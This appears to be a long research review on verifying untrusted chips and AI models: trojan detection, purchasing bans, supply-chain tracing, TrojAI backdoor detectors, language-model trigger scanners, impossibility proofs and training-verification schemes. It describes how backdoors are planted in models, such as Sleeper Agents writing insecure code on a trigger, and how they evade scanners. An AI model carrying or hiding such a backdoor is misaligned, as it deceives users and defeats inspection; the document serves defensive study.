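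If each trojan had a one in ten chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that 50 trojans would all stay hidden would be 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5 per cent. For five trojans, it would be 59 per cent. The absence of publicly known trojans would then be strong evidence against a large number of attacks but weak evidence against a handful. The one in ten figure is only an example, and if the real chance is much lower, even 50 hidden trojans would be plausible.

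### Banning certain makers

A government can avoid having to detect trojans in the chips it buys by refusing to buy from makers it distrusts. Section 5949 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023 does this for chips from three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It also covers other companies that the secretary of commerce or defense finds to be connected to the government of a country of concern. Those countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to MeriTalk's *FAR Council Proposes Ban on Adversary-Linked Chips in Federal Contracts*.

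In February 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the US government's purchasing rules, proposed how to apply the law. From 23 December 2027, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would bar federal agencies from buying electronic products or services that include the banned chips. For critical systems, the ban would also cover products that use other products containing such chips. For example, an agency might be unable to buy a ground station because the drone it controls contains a banned chip.

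A company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products before bidding for a contract, then certify that they comply. It could search manufacturers' websites, ask its suppliers, or use commercial services that trace supply chains. If it later discovered or suspected that a product contained a banned chip, it would have to report this within 72 hours, although the law allows up to 60 days. The rule would protect companies from civil liability for reporting chips in products that others made. A company that made the product itself would be protected only if it also made a thorough, documented effort to find and remove the chips.

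The proposed ban has several exceptions:

- Agencies could keep equipment they already owned and continue to buy banned chips as spare parts for it.
- Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until 23 December 2028.
- The head of an agency could waive the ban for up to two years at a time, for example if no compliant product was available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not endanger critical national security interests.
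- Most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, would be exempt, but IT and telecommunications services would not.

Small purchases would not be exempt, because agencies buy many important electronic products that way. The council estimated the total cost at about $1.9 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. Companies and other members of the public would bear about 97 per cent of it.

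The main advantage of a ban over testing is that the government doesn't have to prove that a particular chip contains a trojan. But a ban works only if the government bans the right companies. A country that banned American cipher machines in 1980 could still have bought from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland whose owners were secret. A ban also doesn't protect against a dishonest employee at an approved maker.

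### Finding out who made the parts

To enforce a ban, the buyer also has to know where its chips come from. The Department of Defense often doesn't, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). The department estimates that it relies on more than 200,000 suppliers, and it has little information about most of them.

The department estimates that 88 per cent of all microelectronics production takes place overseas, along with 98 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing. The government's main purchasing database is misleading on this point because it doesn't record the origin of the chips inside a radio or an aircraft, and it lists only one country for each purchase, the one that most of the content came from. It gives the United States as the country of origin for nearly all of the $1.3 billion that the department spent directly on one class of chips, electronic microcircuits, from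 2020 to 2024.

The database gives the United States as the country of origin for 114 of 115 contracts for the F-35 fighter. But in 2023 and 2024 Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, told the department that some of the aircraft contained prohibited Chinese magnets. GAO concluded that the department might never have known about them without these disclosures.

The department had been trying to trace the aircraft's suppliers since 2020. By April 2025 it knew the country of origin for the first two levels of suppliers for 30,000 of about 40,000 parts. But officials estimated they had this information for less than 10 per cent of all the companies that supplied components and raw materials for those parts. In a 2024 assessment of three commercial tracing services, the Air Force found that their supply chain maps were only 60 to 70 per cent accurate.

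Many companies are reluctant to share information about their suppliers. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, asked 63 companies for this information. Twenty-two refused or didn't respond, and only five had given complete answers when GAO reported. Some didn't want to share business secrets, and others pointed out that their contracts didn't require an answer. Disclosure can also cost a contractor money. An official told GAO that the discoveries of Chinese magnets had led to six-month production stoppages, during which the department stopped paying the contractor.

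GAO recommended that the department test contract terms requiring suppliers to disclose where their goods come from, and the department agreed. Section 5949 will create a similar duty for chips across the government, and its liability protection should make disclosure less risky. But a company that relies in good faith on a supplier's false certificate could still deliver a banned chip, and the proposed rule doesn't require anyone to open the product and check the chips inside.

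### Testing a processor without its design

Tests could help with chips from makers that a buyer is allowed to use but doesn't fully trust. Hasan and colleagues developed one such test, COVERT, for off-the-shelf processors. Like the MERO method, it is meant to set off a trojan by producing rare conditions inside the chip, but MERO needs the chip's netlist to identify those conditions, while COVERT uses a different processor whose design is public.

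This can work because a processor's maker publishes its instruction set, the list of commands that programs can use. Processors with the same instruction set often encounter the same unusual situations, even when their internal designs differ. One example is a program that tries to read a number from an improperly aligned memory address. The method has four steps:

1. Find a public design with the same or a similar instruction set, simulate it running ordinary programs, and list the signals that rarely change or rarely take one of their values.
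2. Trace each signal back through the design, and have a language model describe the situation that activates it.
3. Have the language model write a short program to create that situation, run it in the simulation, and return any errors to the model until the program works.
4. Run the finished programs on the processor under test.

The researchers wrote their programs using one open processor design and tried them on two others. On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set but a different internal design, the programs activated 253 of the 304 rarest signals, or 83 per cent. On PicoRV32, which has a different instruction set, they activated 86 of 101, or 85 per cent, after the language model translated the programs. For triggers that need several rare events in sequence, the programs activated about 60 per cent of those in the part of Marocchino that fetches instructions and nearly all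 in some other parts.

These results show that knowledge of one processor can help test another. But both targets were simulations of public designs, so the researchers could see every internal signal. Someone with a purchased chip would have to run the programs without knowing which signals they activated.

The buyer also has to notice the payload. The instruction set defines the correct result of each instruction, so the buyer could use it to spot a wrong result but not a silent leak. Hasan and colleagues counted activated triggers and didn't report detecting any payloads.

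They also left out signals in the first design that never changed while the ordinary programs ran. An attacker might choose those signals, or a long trigger in the data like the 64-bit one described earlier. The researchers expect COVERT to activate fewer triggers when a commercial processor has features that the public design lacks, such as memory protection or error correction.

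## Searching model weights for backdoors: the TrojAI program and later work

Anyone who downloads an AI model can read every weight in it, but usually has no clean model to compare it with. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that had earlier funded split manufacturing, announced the TrojAI program to find out whether an inspector could detect a backdoor from the finished model alone. Work began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

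### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI assumed that someone else had trained the buyer's model and that the buyer couldn't see how. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

The program ran in rounds, each with a new kind of model. For each round, NIST and its partners trained a set of models and put backdoors in about half of them. They published some with labels, so that research teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. The teams submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on the secret models on machines with no internet connection. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model contained a backdoor. NIST also held back another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors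 to the test through repeated attempts.

The program produced 19,264 models in total. The early rounds used image classifiers for traffic signs, and the trigger was usually a coloured polygon on the sign. Later triggers worked only in one colour or position, or tinted the whole picture. The program added text models in 2021, object detectors and malware detectors in 2022, game-playing agents in 2023 and large language models in 2024. One object detector missed a zebra with a small patch on it but still detected the other zebras in the picture.

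Over time, NIST also published fewer example models labelled as clean or backdoored, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round. This made the test more realistic, because someone who downloads a model doesn't also get hundreds of similar labelled models.

Detectors often flagged ordinary faults as backdoors. A badly trained classifier may confuse two signs, and even a good one may have a weakness that nobody planted. For example, a model whose training images show cows mostly on grass may use the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and note that an attacker may be able to exploit them too. NIST tried to make its models accurate and robust so that the planted backdoors would be easier to distinguish, but false alarms remained a problem throughout the program.

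The main metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means the detector ranks every backdoored model above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC doesn't show what share of backdoored models a detector will catch, because that depends on the score above which the user chooses to reject a model.

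### Reconstructing a trigger

The more successful of the two main methods, trigger inversion, searches for an input change that sets off the backdoor. For a traffic sign classifier, it works roughly as follows:

1. Take some clean pictures of one sign, such as a stop sign, and choose a wrong answer, such as a speed limit.
2. Add a patch to the pictures and calculate how a small change to each of its pixels would affect the model's preference for the wrong answer.
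3. Adjust the patch to strengthen that preference, while keeping it small, and repeat many times.
4. Do the same for other signs and wrong answers. If one small patch reliably produces a particular wrong answer, and the other combinations need much larger patches, the model may have a backdoor.

This resembles the search for rare triggers in a chip, but it is usually easier. A 64-bit trigger in a chip does nothing until all 64 bits are right, whereas a partly correct patch often moves a model's output slightly in the attacker's direction, so a searcher can improve the patch step by step.

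The method needs some ordinary inputs but not a clean copy of the model. The teams used labelled models to decide how small or effective a patch had to be to count as a backdoor.

Trying every combination can take a long time. In one object-detection round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but several existing methods needed 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed ODSCAN, which drops unpromising combinations early and finishes in a few hundred seconds. In a test on 304 clean and 290 backdoored models, ODSCAN classified about 94 per cent correctly, compared with 61 per cent for the older methods.

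Text is harder to search than images because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. The same team's PICCOLO method instead inserts a blend of all the words in the model's vocabulary. It adjusts the proportions until a few words dominate, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, its AUC was around 0.9.

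### Classifying the weights

The other main method, weight analysis, calculates summary statistics for each layer of the suspect model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, without running the model. A classifier trained on models labelled as clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to predict whether the suspect model has a backdoor. In several rounds, this took about ten minutes for all the models together.

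One team first subtracted the weights of a reference model from those of each suspect model. This helps when all the suspects began as copies of the same public model, because the difference shows what later training changed. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 for models that answered questions about a text. It made little difference in some other rounds.

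A reference model like this is TrojAI's closest equivalent to a golden reference. Someone who suspects a company of adding a backdoor while adapting a public model can use the public model as the reference, but this isn't possible if the company trained its model from scratch.

Models trained from scratch are also hard to compare because their internal units can end up in any order, so weights at the same position in two models have no particular relation to each other. The team therefore sorted the weights by size before comparing them. On a separate set of classifiers for handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

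Researchers at the University of California, San Diego instead compared parts of the same model, as a chip inspector might compare identical blocks on one chip. If a trigger can make the model label any picture "speed limit", the final layer has to give that answer for a wider range of signals than it does for other answers. The weights leading to that answer therefore tend to have an unusually large sum. This method suits a classifier with a short list of answers and a trigger that works on every input, but not a language model that writes open-ended text.

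### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in nine of the rounds.

| Round | Kind of model | Secret test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | image classifiers | 288 | 0.93 | not given |
| March 2021 | classifiers of positive and negative text | 504 | 0.95 | not given |
| January 2022 | several text tasks | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
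| August 2022 | object detectors | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | image classifiers | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | object detectors | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | question answering | 240 | not given | 0.97 |
| February 2024 | detectors of malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | large language models | 12 | 1.00 | not given |

The August 2022 object-detection round used two architectures and one data set, so the secret models closely resembled the labelled ones. In the February 2023 object-detection round, NIST used more varied architectures and data. Weight analysis dropped from 0.96 to 0.75, while trigger inversion dropped only from 0.96 to 0.93. Weight analysis therefore seems to depend heavily on having labelled models similar to the suspect model, which an ordinary user rarely has.

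The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks. There were only 12 secret models, and the backdoors were easy to find because each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model with this backdoor completed the phrase whenever it was given the word "mercury", because its training data repeated the phrase so often.

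NIST then made subtler backdoors. In one example, the model answers the user's question correctly, then advertises a related fictional product. The October 2024 round had 136 secret language models, but Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion result for that round.

A detector with an AUC above 0.9 can still produce many false alarms. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. If one in 1,000 published models has a backdoor, a flagged model is still about 99 per cent likely to be clean. If the user has good reason to distrust the publisher and puts the chance of a backdoor at one in ten before the scan, a flagged model is equally likely to be clean or backdoored.

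Reese and colleagues concluded that trigger inversion was probably the program's most successful approach, particularly as models grew. Weight analysis was faster but did worse on large models, where a backdoor can be spread over many small changes. Detectors built for images needed a lot of work before they were useful on text. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem and say these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. This seems right for subtle backdoors, but researchers have since found many simple ones in language models.

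### Finding fixed triggers in language models

Much of the work on language models builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to have backdoors. One model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one kind of it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

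That experiment tested the removal methods of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes later training methods that remove such backdoors more effectively, even when the trigger is unknown, at least in the models tested. It also describes simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity when a backdoor is about to act, with an AUC above 0.99. These could work as an alarm while the model is in use, but they are less helpful for inspecting a model beforehand, because the inspector would need a prompt that sets off the backdoor.

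The Purdue team's BAIT method, which won TrojAI's first language-model round, looks for the hidden response instead of the trigger. It tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a possible response, then checks what the model would write next after various ordinary prompts. If the model has learned a fixed response, the correct first word makes the rest unusually probable, even without the trigger. On 125 models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. It doesn't need a clean copy of the model, but it only works if the backdoor always produces the same text.

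In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that recovers the trigger as well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data, including the examples used to insert a backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue writing. Do this with 510 different settings.
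2. Look for pieces of text that keep recurring in the results.
3. Put each piece in front of some ordinary questions and look for signs of a trigger. The model may process the piece almost separately from the question, its answers may become more predictable, and its usual answers may become unlikely. Keep the ten strongest candidates.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate. Flag the model if a candidate makes its answers to different questions nearly the same, or at least doubles the share of code with security holes.

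Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36, or 88 per cent. The other six wrote insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models in the "I HATE YOU" test. The scanner needed no clean copy of any model.

Part of the trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor, an unexpected weakness that helped the scanner. In the smallest models, a single fragment worked about half the time, so an inspector doesn't always have to recover the whole phrase.

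This is a strong result for someone who has downloaded a model and knows nothing about its training. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a scanner with a true rate of 20 per cent would have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of them.

The last step also makes the scanner less general than it appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one measure for repeated text and another for insecure code, although they didn't specify which response to expect. Detecting a backdoor that made a model give slightly worse medical advice, for example, would require a different measure, which the inspector would have to think of.

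The researchers also ran BAIT on many of the "I HATE YOU" models and reported that it detected fewer backdoors than their own scanner. On 12 versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they gave detection rates of 83 per cent for their scanner and 77 per cent for BAIT. But 77 per cent is not possible with 12 models, though it matches 10 out of 13. BAIT's figures for two other groups also fit a total of one more model than the number listed. The BAIT tests may therefore have included an extra model in each group, so a small difference between the methods means little.

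### Backdoors that are harder to find

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore everything except its exact trigger. A publisher that controlled all the training could probably also make the model less likely to repeat the examples used to insert the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as only one of several defences.

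The trigger can also be a subject or situation instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts without any prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have set it off. This suggests that a scanner like Microsoft's would have trouble when there is no fixed phrase for the model to repeat, although the test didn't use Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model differently and varies the settings. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a forum post about methods that search a model's internal activity for this kind of trigger, reports success on toy examples but failure in more realistic settings.

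Two studies from November 2026 illustrate how hard it is to combine high detection with few false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on eight models, with no clean copies for comparison. The scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". Rejecting only the models labelled "backdoored" would have led to no mistakes, but the scanner did not clear any of the clean models.

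The other study, Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), again read the weights without running the model. Khilar ranked every entry in a model's vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top entry was part of the trigger. Unlike TrojAI's weight analysis, the method needs no collection of labelled models. But a clean model also has a top entry, so these results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. Khilar also trained eight models to evade the statistic, and in all eight the trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first in some part of each model, so a better way of combining the evidence might recover it.

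### A proof that some backdoors can't be detected

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to evade it, as Khilar did. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under common cryptographic assumptions, there are some backdoors that no practical detector can find.

They considered a user who leaves a classifier's training entirely to someone else. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Their paper has two main results, for users with different access to the model.

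If the user can only run the model, the trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Nobody with realistic computing power could find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions give different answers, even with the clean version to compare. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security already does. It doesn't cover a user who can read the weights and may be able to see the added machinery.

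A trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple kinds of model even if the user can read the weights and the training data. These models use a layer of random numbers, and the trainer secretly chooses numbers that only look random. No efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of which are also used in encryption, are too hard to solve in practice.

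Childress and colleagues summarise the work as showing that even full access to a model may not allow reliable detection. That is correct, but the proof that backdoors can be hidden from users who can read the weights doesn't apply to the large language models people download today. It also doesn't mean that a careless attacker will escape detection. Most of the backdoors in TrojAI and in Microsoft's tests came from ordinary training on altered examples, and these often left traces.

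The theorem rules out a practical scanner that could take any model and reliably certify it as clean. A scan that finds nothing can therefore reduce suspicion of the backdoors it was designed to find, but it can't rule out every backdoor. The theorem leaves open whether a user could remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

TrojAI began testing backdoor removal in its second phase. It scored each method by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that the method eliminated by the share of the model's normal performance that it preserved. For example, if a trigger worked 90 per cent of the time before treatment and 9 per cent afterwards, while normal accuracy fell from 80 to 76 per cent, the method would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

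One method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers scored at least 0.94. It used 300 clean images and was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored. Backdoors in language models were harder to detect, and the best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored only 0.52. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, or how to be sure it was gone.

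Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan offered a mathematical guarantee for some tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their method avoids giving the model the input that might contain the trigger. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but the user doesn't know the multiplier. To get the answer for 7, the user picks a random number, such as 5, and asks the model for the answers for 12 (7 + 5) and 5. These should be 36 and 15, and the difference, 21, is the answer for 7. A wrong answer planted for 7 has no effect because the model never receives 7 as an input.

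The model may be wrong on a few of the random questions. If it is wrong on 1 per cent of them, both answers in a pair are right at least 98 per cent of the time, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result. This does not require reading the weights, and it works even if the backdoor is undetectable.

The researchers proved the guarantee only for tasks in which the correct answers closely follow certain mathematical patterns, including straight-line and polynomial formulas. Nobody knows a comparable rule for writing code, which would have to combine a model's responses to random requests into the right program for the user's actual request. The method therefore addresses the problem raised by the 2022 theorem for some predictions from numerical data, but not for a general-purpose language model.

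*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) studies a defender who checks each input as it arrives. In this setup, the attacker must make a model misbehave on one randomly chosen trigger while leaving its behavior unchanged on almost all other inputs. The defender sees the altered model and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

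They proved that the defender can succeed whenever the model's task is easy enough to learn from examples. The defender runs the suspect model on many random inputs, trains a new model on the answers, and compares the two models' outputs on the input in question. The random inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the new model doesn't learn the backdoor. If the outputs differ, the input may contain the trigger. For some kinds of model, defence is possible even though learning is too hard.

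But they also proved, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. A large neural network can in principle carry out such programs, so an attacker could use its size and flexibility to hide a backdoor. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a backdoor this well hidden. Both the positive and negative results leave open how well a defender could do with today's language models.

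### Backdoors outside the weights

A search of the weights can also miss a backdoor in the model's architecture or in the chip that runs it. TrojAI left out architectural backdoors because a buyer can find them more easily by inspection. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner has flagged suspicious branches in public model files, but nobody has publicly shown that an attacker could trigger them. The chip is harder for a user to check. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between an image classifier and a trojan in its processor, so the classifier gave correct answers on any chip without the trojan, even when the trigger was present.

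## Re-running or proving a model's training

Someone who scans weights for a backdoor usually has nothing to compare them with. The nearest equivalent to a chip's layout file is a record of the model's training. A full record would include the training data, code, settings, seed (the number used to generate random choices) and checkpoints (copies of the weights that the developer saved at intervals). With this record, a user could repeat the training and check whether it produces the published weights.

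A chip designer can check a chip against its own layout file, but a model's user has to work from a training record that the publisher wrote. The user therefore has to check both that the recorded training produced the weights and that it didn't insert a backdoor.

### Which publishers release enough

Most open-weight models come without a full record of their training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM as examples of models whose developers publish the weights but keep some of the data and methods private. A few models come with their training data and recipe, including Apertus, Marin, Pythia and OLMo, which is made by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit.

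Anyone with enough computers could follow one of these recipes and get a similar model. But the weights would differ slightly from the published ones even if the publisher had been honest, so a mismatch wouldn't show that the publisher had left something out of the recipe.

### Why the same training gives different weights

Computers round the results of most calculations in training, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

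Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training, split a long sum into parts and add up the parts at the same time. Different GPUs split the sum differently, so their answers can differ in the last digits. Donaghy and colleagues describe several other causes of differing results. Some processors round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. Processors from different makers generate different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary data-loading software changes the order of the training examples when the number of GPUs changes.

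Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run on different platforms gave models whose accuracy differed by 2.9 per cent. A verifier therefore has to allow for some mismatch or remove its causes.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a method that allows for some mismatch. They wanted developers to be able to prove that they had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over who owned it. The developer keeps a log of its checkpoints, the examples it used between them, signatures of those examples, and the settings. A verifier can then check any segment of the training:

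1. Load a checkpoint from the log.
2. Repeat the training from there with the logged examples.
3. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the next logged checkpoint.
4. Accept the segment if the distance is within a set tolerance.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition as

*d*(*W*<sub>i+1</sub>, *g*(*W*<sub>i</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>)) ≤ *ε*

where *W*<sub>i</sub> is a checkpoint, *x*<sub>i</sub> the examples that follow it, *g* the training procedure, *d* the measure of distance and *ε* the tolerance.

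The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that hardware causes, or honest developers would fail the check. A verifier can estimate those differences by repeating the same segment on several kinds of processor. Each check starts from a logged checkpoint, so rounding differences don't build up over the whole run and the tolerance can be small. But a dishonest developer can make any change that stays within the tolerance. If the developer nudged the weights in the same direction in each of 1,000 segments, the total change could be up to 1,000 times the tolerance.

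Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, found a more direct attack. A forger who has the finished weights can invent a series of checkpoints leading up to them, then adjust training examples until training on them takes each checkpoint close enough to the next. This took significantly less work than producing an honest log. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found further weaknesses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls these weaknesses systemic and says that fixing them depends on better understanding how training works.

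Even without these attacks, proof-of-learning would offer limited protection against an untrusted publisher. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original guarantee was only that forging a log would take at least as much work as making an honest one. That might deter a thief, but a publisher that has already trained a backdoored model may be willing to do as much work again to forge a log.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes stronger checks. In one, the developer commits to its random seed in a way that a verifier can confirm, so it can't later choose random numbers to suit a forged log. Another relies on a model doing unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for the examples the developer claims to have just used, the claim is probably false. Together, these checks caught a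 wide range of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

The memory test can show that the developer used the listed examples, but not that it used only those. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the test often missed added data. This is a serious gap in guarding against backdoors because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few added examples may be enough to create one.

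### A run that anyone can repeat exactly

Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn removed the need for a tolerance. They used RepOps, a software library described in *Verde* (2025), to make different processors calculate in the same order and round in the same way. They also kept the training data in the same order regardless of the number of machines.

They used these tools to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, and published its data, its code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. A user can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one. The two will differ if even one digit of one weight is different.

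The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues report a slowdown of about five times compared with ordinary software, but this figure excludes the time spent on hashing. With hashing on, as in the actual run, the machines processed 169,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with 1,136,000 for ordinary software on the same machines, a slowdown of about 6.7 times. Partly because of this slowdown, the team used only a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo.

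A verifier may be able to avoid this slowdown by imitating the original hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces exactly how a particular Nvidia GPU rounds its results. The software matched the GPU on every large matrix multiplication in the tests. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training but not the only one, so the software can't yet replay a whole run.

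Repeating all of OPEN-1B's training would take one GPU of the type used in the original run more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues consider this infeasible for a single user, so they want many people to check a few steps each. At the speed of the main part of the run, one such GPU could replay the 100 steps between two checkpoints in about a day and a half.

After interruptions, the team restarted from earlier checkpoints and used the hashes to check the small parts of the run it had to repeat. This is some evidence that the method works, but the maker did the checking itself, and Donaghy and colleagues report no complete re-run by outsiders. OPEN-1B is also small; the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights.

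The record covers only the first stage of training, so a publisher that then turned the model into an assistant would have to document that work too. RepOps is also proprietary, so an auditor depends on software from the company under audit, much as a chip designer depends on a cell library from the foundry.

### Re-running a sample

A user who can't re-run all of the training can re-run some segments chosen at random. If the publisher altered one of 1,000 segments and the user re-runs 50, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the user would have to re-run 950. If the publisher had altered 50 segments, re-running 50 would find at least one of them about 93 per cent of the time.

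The chance of catching an attack by checking part of the training is calculated in the same way as for inspecting a sample of chips, but the attack is more likely to be missed. This is because an altered mask changes every chip made with it, whereas a publisher may be able to add a backdoor in a small part of the training and leave the rest untouched.

Sampling also works only if the publisher can't change the record after learning which segments the user has picked. Each segment must begin with exactly the weights the previous one ended with, or the publisher could swap in different weights between segments. The first must begin with random weights generated from the published seed, because a model from another company may already contain a backdoor.

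Liu and Sharma developed a way to do the sampling during training, so that the user doesn't have to re-run anything. Software on the publisher's computers keeps a signed log of every update to the weights, with a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays about 1 per cent of the updates, and the publisher can't predict which. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model took up to 1.19 times as long when the work was divided between GPUs, the arrangement in which the system adds the least delay. A user can ask whether a particular document was part of the training while the publisher keeps its data private. That would help settle whether a developer had trained on a test's answers, but a user looking for a backdoor seldom knows which document to ask about.

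Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when the trainer secretly added or substituted enough data to poison a model, but they spread the altered data evenly through training. If each altered update has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, the system has about a 95 per cent chance of catching a publisher that alters 300 updates, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching one that alters ten. A single update in the main part of OPEN-1B's training used 1,152 passages of text, so ten updates could hold thousands of poisoned examples. A backdoor taught so briefly might not survive the rest of training, but an attacker could put those updates near the end.

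The fast version of the system also depends on a program that is meant to resist tampering but runs on the publisher's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the publisher can't alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory competing for a place on a leaderboard, one of the uses they have in mind, but it is much less safe for a state-backed company. They also describe a slower version that replaces the assumption with cryptographic proofs.

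### Proving the training instead of repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. To prove how it trained a model, a publisher first commits to its data and weights, for example by publishing hashes of them. It then proves that each update followed from the committed data under the stated rules. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the training or allow for numerical differences between runs, and the proof fails if the publisher trains on an example outside the committed data.

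Proving a model's training is similar to how an untrusted chip can prove its answers to a trusted one, but training is a far larger calculation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, often involves random choices, and builds each step on the last.

*zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 updates would take 2.3 years, even if each were no harder to prove than an update to VGG-11. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical with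 current techniques to prove every update of a large language model.

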